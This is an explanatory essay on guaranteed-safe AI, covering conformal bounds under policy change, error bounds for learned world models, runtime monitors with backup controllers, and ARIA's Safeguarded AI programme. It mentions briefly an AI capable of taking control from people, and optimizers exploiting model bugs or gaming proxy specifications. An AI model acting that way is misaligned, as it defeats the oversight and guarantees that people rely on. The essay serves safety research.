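A policy optimizer breaks the condition that the runs be exchangeable. In the stiffening-spring example, the large network is almost exact between positions −1 and 1. If each calibration run applies a random steady push between −1.1 and 1.1, the weight settles where the network is almost exact, and the conformal radius is close to zero. The optimizer then chooses a push of 10, for which the network's predicted position is wrong by almost 4. Every run of the new policy falls outside the tube, even though the radius was correctly calculated to leave at most 10% of runs outside.

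Any average-case guarantee, such as a low average loss, can fail in this way. Testing many policies on old data and picking one that looks safe does not solve the problem either. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this favours policies that happen to look safer in the data than they are. A conformal guarantee that holds for a policy fixed in advance therefore does not apply to one chosen using the conformal sets.

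New calibration runs would give a valid radius for the new policy, but someone would have to run that policy before knowing whether it was safe. The planner would then use the new radius to change the policy again, and those runs would be out of date too. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study this circle with a car and a pedestrian. The car plans around a tube that should contain the pedestrian, but the pedestrian reacts to the car. Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before each change of policy:

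new radius ≥ measured radius + s·(size of the policy change)

where s limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's controls. The new policy depends on the new radius, so the planner must find both together. A shortcut uses κ, which is s multiplied by the most that the planner changes its policy per unit of change in the radius. If the measured radius q is no larger than the current radius r, the next one is

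(q + κ·r)/(1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, the measured radius was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1.02 metres.

The guarantee requires the first radius to be safe already and the dynamics to have known Lipschitz constants, and the shortcut requires κ to be below 1. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it did not cover the quadcopter test, although the radius settled there anyway. Each update also has a separate chance, set at 5% in the tests, that the calibration runs were misleading.

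In the car test, the predictor deliberately omitted the pedestrian's reaction, and the tube was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated after every policy change but left out the correction, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stopped changing. With the correction, coverage stayed at the target throughout. In the quadcopter test, coverage did not collapse even without the correction, and none of the methods caused a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside similar partners, so they behaved much the same whatever the planner did. The correction matters most when a new policy greatly changes the system's behaviour.

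*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for another family of controllers. It assumes a known function that bounds how much the error score can change between any two policies. Both methods therefore rely on an assumption about how the system responds to untried actions, which conformal prediction had seemed to avoid.

Prinster and colleagues limit the policy instead. They start from a policy known to be safe and cap how much more likely a new policy can make any action, for example at five times the safe policy's probability. Their program estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's recorded results, and adds a margin for limited data. It then picks the loosest cap for which the risk estimate is below the user's limit at that cap and at every stricter one. In use, the program samples actions from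 the new policy and rejects some of them to respect the cap.

In the spring example, if the safe policy never pushes harder than 1.1, the method would rule out the push of 10, because no finite cap permits an action that the safe policy never takes. The method needs a stationary environment, exact action probabilities for both policies and a bounded measure of harm. It does not need an accurate world model, since the recorded harms come from the real environment. Long rollouts would be difficult because the ratios multiply. If a policy makes each of 50 successive actions 1.1 times as likely, it makes the whole sequence about 117 times as likely.

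The environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, and capping the policy's actions does not protect against such changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density and road visibility as examples, and notes that calibration data from before such a change cannot simply be reused.

### Models with known equations

An engineer who knows the equations that govern a system can find part of ε without measuring the system. Jakeman and colleagues describe physics-informed neural networks, which include physical constraints in the training loss, and models trained without data, only by reducing how much they violate known equations. The size of the violation, called the residual, also gives an error bound.

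For the ordinary frictionless spring with k = 1 and the motor off, acceleration plus position is always zero. Suppose a network outputs a smooth path q(t) that starts with the correct position and velocity, and its residual, q″(t) + q(t), always stays within 0.001 of zero. The network's position error after t time units is then at most 0.001·t, or 0.01 after ten units. The engineer can compute this bound without knowing the true path. The residual must stay small at every moment, not just at the moments used in training. Since it depends only on the weights and a known equation, a verifier can try to prove that it stays small.

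This bound limits the distance from the equation's solution. If a real spring also has a friction force of 0.1 times its velocity, its swings shrink to about 61% of their original size after ten time units. A network with a residual of zero on the frictionless equation would still predict swings of the original size.

Known equations also help engineers check a surrogate, a fast model that stands in for a slower solver. The solver defines the correct output for every input, a reference that a model fitted to raw observations lacks, so an engineer can check the surrogate at a state absent from the training data by running the solver there. If the solver is as simple as the Euler program, a verifier can subtract its two update lines from the network's formula and bound the difference over a whole region, without samples or an estimated Lipschitz constant. Once the engineer sets a tolerance,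 such as 0.001, the surrogate has a complete specification, and any prediction further than that from the solver's output violates it, even if retraining is the only practical repair.

The network that predicts the velocity of the Humboldt Glacier is a surrogate of this kind. Its distance from the real glacier is at most the sum of three gaps:

1. From the network to the solver, which engineers can measure by running both and can sometimes bound by proof.
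2. From the solver to its equations, which they can estimate by refining the solver's steps, once code verification has shown that it has no bug like Feldt's overflow.
3. From the equations to the ice, which only measurements of the glacier can reveal.

If modellers had instead fitted the network to satellite measurements of the ice, the three gaps would become one, and there would be no solver to run at an unmeasured state. The modellers could still bound that gap with a Lipschitz constant, a norm or conformal prediction, but each bound would depend on an assumption about unmeasured ice.

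Even with a perfect surrogate, the gap between the equations and reality remains. Jakeman and colleagues call this gap model structure error and write that validation can only partly assess it, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions of use. In their glacier example, modellers validate a model against changes over the last decade and then use it to predict the glacier's ice loss by 2100, under conditions that have not yet been measured. They report progress for hybrid models, in which reliable equations surround a less reliable fitted part, but consider the methods for purely learned models still undeveloped.

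## What this leaves for guaranteed-safe AI

Proofs about networks and bounds on their errors are ingredients of guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for certifying AI systems before anyone relies on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable system, because testers may miss a failure that a new situation or a hostile user later triggers. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, which depends on a world model.

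### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
2. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit that converges as computation increases. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to show that its behaviour or outputs are acceptable. The guarantee therefore depends mostly on whether the specification and the world model can be trusted.

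The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overapproximate those effects "if feasible". An overapproximation includes everything that could happen, and possibly some things that could not. For the object on a track, the network's prediction plus a valid error bound of 0.1 is an overapproximation. Where overapproximation isn't feasible, a system can have a valid guarantee about the model and still be unsafe in the world.

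Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 is having no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, such as the Doom model or the video generators for robots. Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, which state what causes what and with what probability. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, meaning it allows everything the physical system can do. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

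The scale mainly reflects how well people can justify a model rather than how accurate it is. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, but the explicit Euler program for the spring would not qualify. Although the program is short and readable, its simulated spring gains energy, while a real one loses it.

### What each part of the guarantee claims

A guarantee about a learned world model combines several claims. Mathematicians can prove some of them, while others depend on measurements or on judgement.

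| Part | Claim | Kind of claim | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Meeting the written limits prevents the harms that matter | Judgement, informed by evidence | Domain experts, regulators and the people affected |
| Weights | The network's exact function has a stated property throughout a region | Mathematical | A verifier, whose proof a separate program checks |
| Program that runs the weights | Its output stays within a stated distance of the exact function | Mathematical, for stated rules of arithmetic | Software verification engineers |
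| Error bound | The real next state lies within ε of the prediction | Empirical, except for the gap to a known solver | Experimenters with access to the real system |
| Policy | It meets the specification in every system that the bound allows | Mathematical | A verifier, whose proof a separate program checks |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | Mathematical | Specialists who can read or rewrite it |
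| Hardware and sensors | They behave as the proofs assume | Empirical | Manufacturers and independent testers |
| Runtime monitor | It raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside the bound | Mathematical, if the sensors are accurate | Software verification engineers |
| Backup controller | It reaches a safe state from wherever an alarm can occur | Mathematical for its own world model, empirical for that model's accuracy | Verification engineers and experimenters |

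A verifier can use the error bound to prove that the object on the track stays below the engineer's upper limit of 2.5, but no proof can show that 2.5 is the right limit. If the engineer had measured the distance to a wall from the wrong end of the track, the limit would be wrong even though every mathematical claim in the table would still be true.

Specifications for more open-ended tasks are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it when a system optimizes against the substitute. The same selection effect makes model errors dangerous. Their framework also allows specifications with learned components, such as a network that recognizes whether a person is in the way. Such a specification can have fitting errors of its own, as the classifier that rewarded false grasps in WoVR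 may have had.

The proof checker is the easiest part to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI systems to search for proofs and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. However, even a correct checker would accept a valid proof that starts from a false error bound.

A footnote in their paper gives a simple rule for how model errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

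(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. Lobel and Parr's bound on planning losses uses the same expression for the probability mass that the model and the real environment still have in common.

The rule is correct only if ε holds in the states the certified policy reaches. So after each policy update, the verifier has to repeat the proof, and experimenters may have to measure the error again.

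### Hand-written and audited models

Engineers have written adequate world models for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the operating conditions. These models can still contain bugs and approximation errors, but engineers can look for the two separately, as they can in the spring simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand. They suggest that language models could write much of the code as probabilistic programs, which combine ordinary code with uncertain quantities. Human experts would then audit the code, and the main difficulty would be making the models' predictions accurate.

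This approach makes the model readable code again, so people can repair specific errors. However, a language model can leave out friction as easily as an engineer can, and auditors find only the errors they recognize. Feldt's overflow was in hand-written code, and he found it only after the optimizer had exploited it.

### Learned models with an error bound

A team that cannot interpret a network can instead bound its error. The network will still have fitting errors, but a valid bound ε on its distance from the real system covers all of them, including those caused by bugs in the training code or in a simulator.

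A network with a valid error bound ε for every relevant state would overapproximate the real system, as the definition requires, even if nobody understood its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues would still prefer an interpretable model, because people need grounds for trusting it. An error bound can provide those grounds, but it usually rests on assumptions about unmeasured states. If those assumptions are false, the fitting error could exceed ε without the proof showing it.

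### A distribution over models

Another approach keeps several models, gives each one a starting probability, and uses Bayesian induction to raise or lower that probability according to how well the model predicts the data. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has developed a proposal of this kind.

Suppose an engineer considers two laws for the stiffening spring: the correct pull, q + 0.1q³, and the straight line that fits it best between −1 and 1, which is 1.06q. If both laws start with equal odds, 100 readings with a random error of 0.1 will typically favour the correct one by only about three to one. A single fitted network might continue the wrong line and show no uncertainty. A verifier that considers both laws would calculate that a push of 10 makes the weight settle at 3.9 under the correct law and 9.4 under the straight line. If the specification requires it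 to settle below 5, the verifier would put the risk of a violation at about one in four.

After 1,000 readings, the odds for the correct law would typically be about 100,000 to one. But suppose the track also has a hard stop at position 2. A theory with the stop and one without it make the same predictions between −1 and 1, so readings from that range can never change their relative odds. If the engineer leaves the stop out of the candidate theories, no amount of data will add it. This resembles capacity error, because the method can't represent the correct answer.

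Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to also represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. The verifier could then check that the policy keeps the system safe if the stop happens, whatever its probability. But somebody still has to think of the stop, or write a set of theories broad enough to include it.

Calculating the exact probabilities is rarely practical, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose approximating them with neural networks or with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps a random sample of theories and updates it as data arrive. The distinction between bugs and approximation errors partly returns here, because the starting odds, the candidate theories and the data define exact probabilities that serve as a specification for the program. Under standard conditions, the error of a Monte Carlo estimate falls in proportion to 1/√N for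 N samples, so a tester can check whether more samples reduce it at that rate. A mistake in the formula that compares theories with data would leave an error that does not shrink, however many samples are used. No such rate is known for a neural network that estimates the same probabilities.

### Learned knowledge turned into code

A team could also train a network and then extract what it has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues describe tools that would examine a network's internals and rewrite its algorithm as ordinary code, which a verifier could check more easily than the weights. For the stiffening spring, the ideal result would be one line, pull = q + 0.1q³.

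Distilled code can still contain the network's fitting errors, and distillation adds its own error if the code does not match the network. A verifier might be able to bound that mismatch over a region. The code might also be more accurate than the network, as it would be on the spring, where the cubic formula is correct beyond position 1, unlike the network's straight line.

Reading the code could also expose a bug that the network had copied. For a network trained on the faulty brake simulator, the distilled code might read "if force > 1000, stress = 0", which an engineer would question. The engineer could then correct the rule in one line, if somebody knew what the stress should be.

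This works best when the network has learned a short rule. A video model with 1.4 billion weights may contain no such rule for how a cloth folds or a handle bends. Another option is to distill the policy and prove its safety directly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be simpler than the policy in some domains. For example, the rules of chess take far fewer lines than a program that plays well. They say only experience will show which approach is easier in other domains.

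### Objections about the physical world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that a proof is always about symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the situations that matter most. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software is free of certain faults, but not that the craft will land safely. The critics expect the same limit to apply to AI systems that act in the physical world, at least in the near future.

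Their clearest example is biology, where proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it could do inside a human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells. Even with perfect laws, a modeller would need detailed measurements of the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this last point, writing that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that modellers would have to infer from data because physics alone does not supply them.

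Proponents reply that many useful guarantees need much less. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof about that comparison requires no simulation of a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but it moves the difficulty from the world model to the specification, since a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. The paper also proposes an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a sequence is below a cautious limit. That system needs a model linking molecular structure to disease, so the critics' objection applies to it in full.

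Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a guarantee. The critics say that engineers who model bridges get estimates of failure rates, not certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Their definition of a guarantee accepts a limit on the probability of failure, so it does not require certainty. But a limit is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, and bridge builders had more than a century of collapses to help them correct their models.

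Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This is better evidence that accurate models can exist than that safety proofs are possible. The system needs only one plan that works, and it can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. The accurate model might also exist only in weights that nobody can audit.

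The most general reply from advocates of guaranteed-safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The claim that an object always lands within 0.1 of its predicted position is explicit enough for experimenters to try to disprove it. The assumptions in a large network are less explicit, because an auditor can inspect its weights but can't tell from them which assumptions to test.

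### Objections about people

Other critics argue that a model of physics and nature would not be enough, because AI systems also affect people's beliefs, agreements and institutions. For example, a true statement can mislead someone who reads it out of context, so a world model would have to represent what people already believe and how they understand one another.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that many world models will have to include human behaviour, and doubt that a model of it could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic model, which lists things a person might do without giving their probabilities. The verifier then checks that the system is safe for all of them. A single model can also combine different levels of rigour, with strong models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour.

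Nondeterminism works when physics limits what people can do. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, and a car needs 3 seconds to stop. The car will avoid a collision if it never comes within stopping distance of anyone who is within 6 metres of its path. Engineers don't need to model pedestrians' psychology to guarantee this, but the car would have to drive very slowly on a street with busy pavements. They can let it drive faster by assuming that people won't do certain things, such as step into the road without looking, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

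A chatbot is harder to handle in this way. If the world model allows readers to do anything with an answer, some reader could misuse almost any answer, and no useful answer would pass verification. If it allows only likely behaviour, the designers need the social model that the critics say is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust specification of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

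People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they get used to them, which would invalidate safety figures from earlier test drives. This change would also invalidate a fixed error bound on a learned traffic model.

### Monitoring predictions at runtime

Any world model may be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking it while the system runs. A monitor compares each prediction with what happens next. If the two differ by more than the error bound, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching the system off is not always safe, because a moving car, for example, still needs steering.

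The monitor turns an assumption about all future states into one that the system tests at every step. It can show that ε is wrong but cannot prove that it is correct. It works whatever caused the error and needs no access to the network's weights.

The weakness of monitoring is that it detects an error only after the system has acted. Suppose the policy applies a steady push of 10 to the stiffening spring, starting from rest, and a monitor with an accurate sensor raises an alarm when the real pull differs from the network's prediction by more than 0.1. The alarm comes at about position 1.53, when the weight is already moving at a speed of 5.3. The weight then coasts to about 4.1 if the backup turns the motor off, and still reaches about 2.6 if the backup pushes back with the full force of 10.

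The backup could keep the weight below position 2 only if the weight reached 1.53 no faster than about 3.4. The verifier could impose this speed limit in advance, but calculating it requires knowing how the spring behaves between 1.53 and 2, where the learned model fails. The backup therefore needs a world model that remains valid when the main one does not. This model can be much cruder, for example a lower limit on the spring's pull, because the backup only has to stop the weight.

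Some errors give no useful warning. With the faulty brake simulator, the first discrepancy would appear only after the controller had applied the excessive force. No sensor can check other predictions in time, such as whether a chemical will cause illness years later.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period gives model errors less time to accumulate and makes the proof easier. But a policy that is safe for the next ten steps may still lead to a state with no safe action. Each certificate therefore has to show that the system can reach a safe state when the period ends.

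### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice, initially under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April that nine teams across the UK would work on the applications part of the programme.

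ARIA explained its change of plan in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), saying that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to build tools for them than to develop specialized systems. Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

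According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems but let the existing projects finish.

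Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of it avoids the hardest problems in the table. The specification of a secure program concerns what the program does, and its world model can consist mainly of assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers in trials that included a manned helicopter. This shows that a proof about software can hold on real hardware under real attack, but it provides no evidence about learned predictions of how a helicopter flies.

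Some of ARIA's other projects are closer to learned world models. The *Safeguarded AI* list of 22 theory projects includes one on building world models from simplified descriptions at several scales and another on certificates for random systems. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. *ARIA SAGEflex* concerns power grids. Reinforcement learning could coordinate many small devices on a grid, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

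ARIA's thesis and programme page describe no demonstration that certifies a policy against a learned world model, although an individual project may be using such a model. The thesis says the programme's tools should handle neural networks, mainly as controllers and as certificates. A neural certificate is a learned function that proves a property if it passes a check, such as the energy-like quantity in the drone benchmark. An AI system can find the function by trial and error, and a small trusted program then checks it. A certificate for a learned model would still need a separate bound on the model's error.

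Ammann expects the programme to move towards energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Some of these systems would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. For a learned world model, the error bound is the assumption that most needs auditing. The proposed tools can help an auditor look for counterexamples to the bound, but they cannot replace measurements of the real system.
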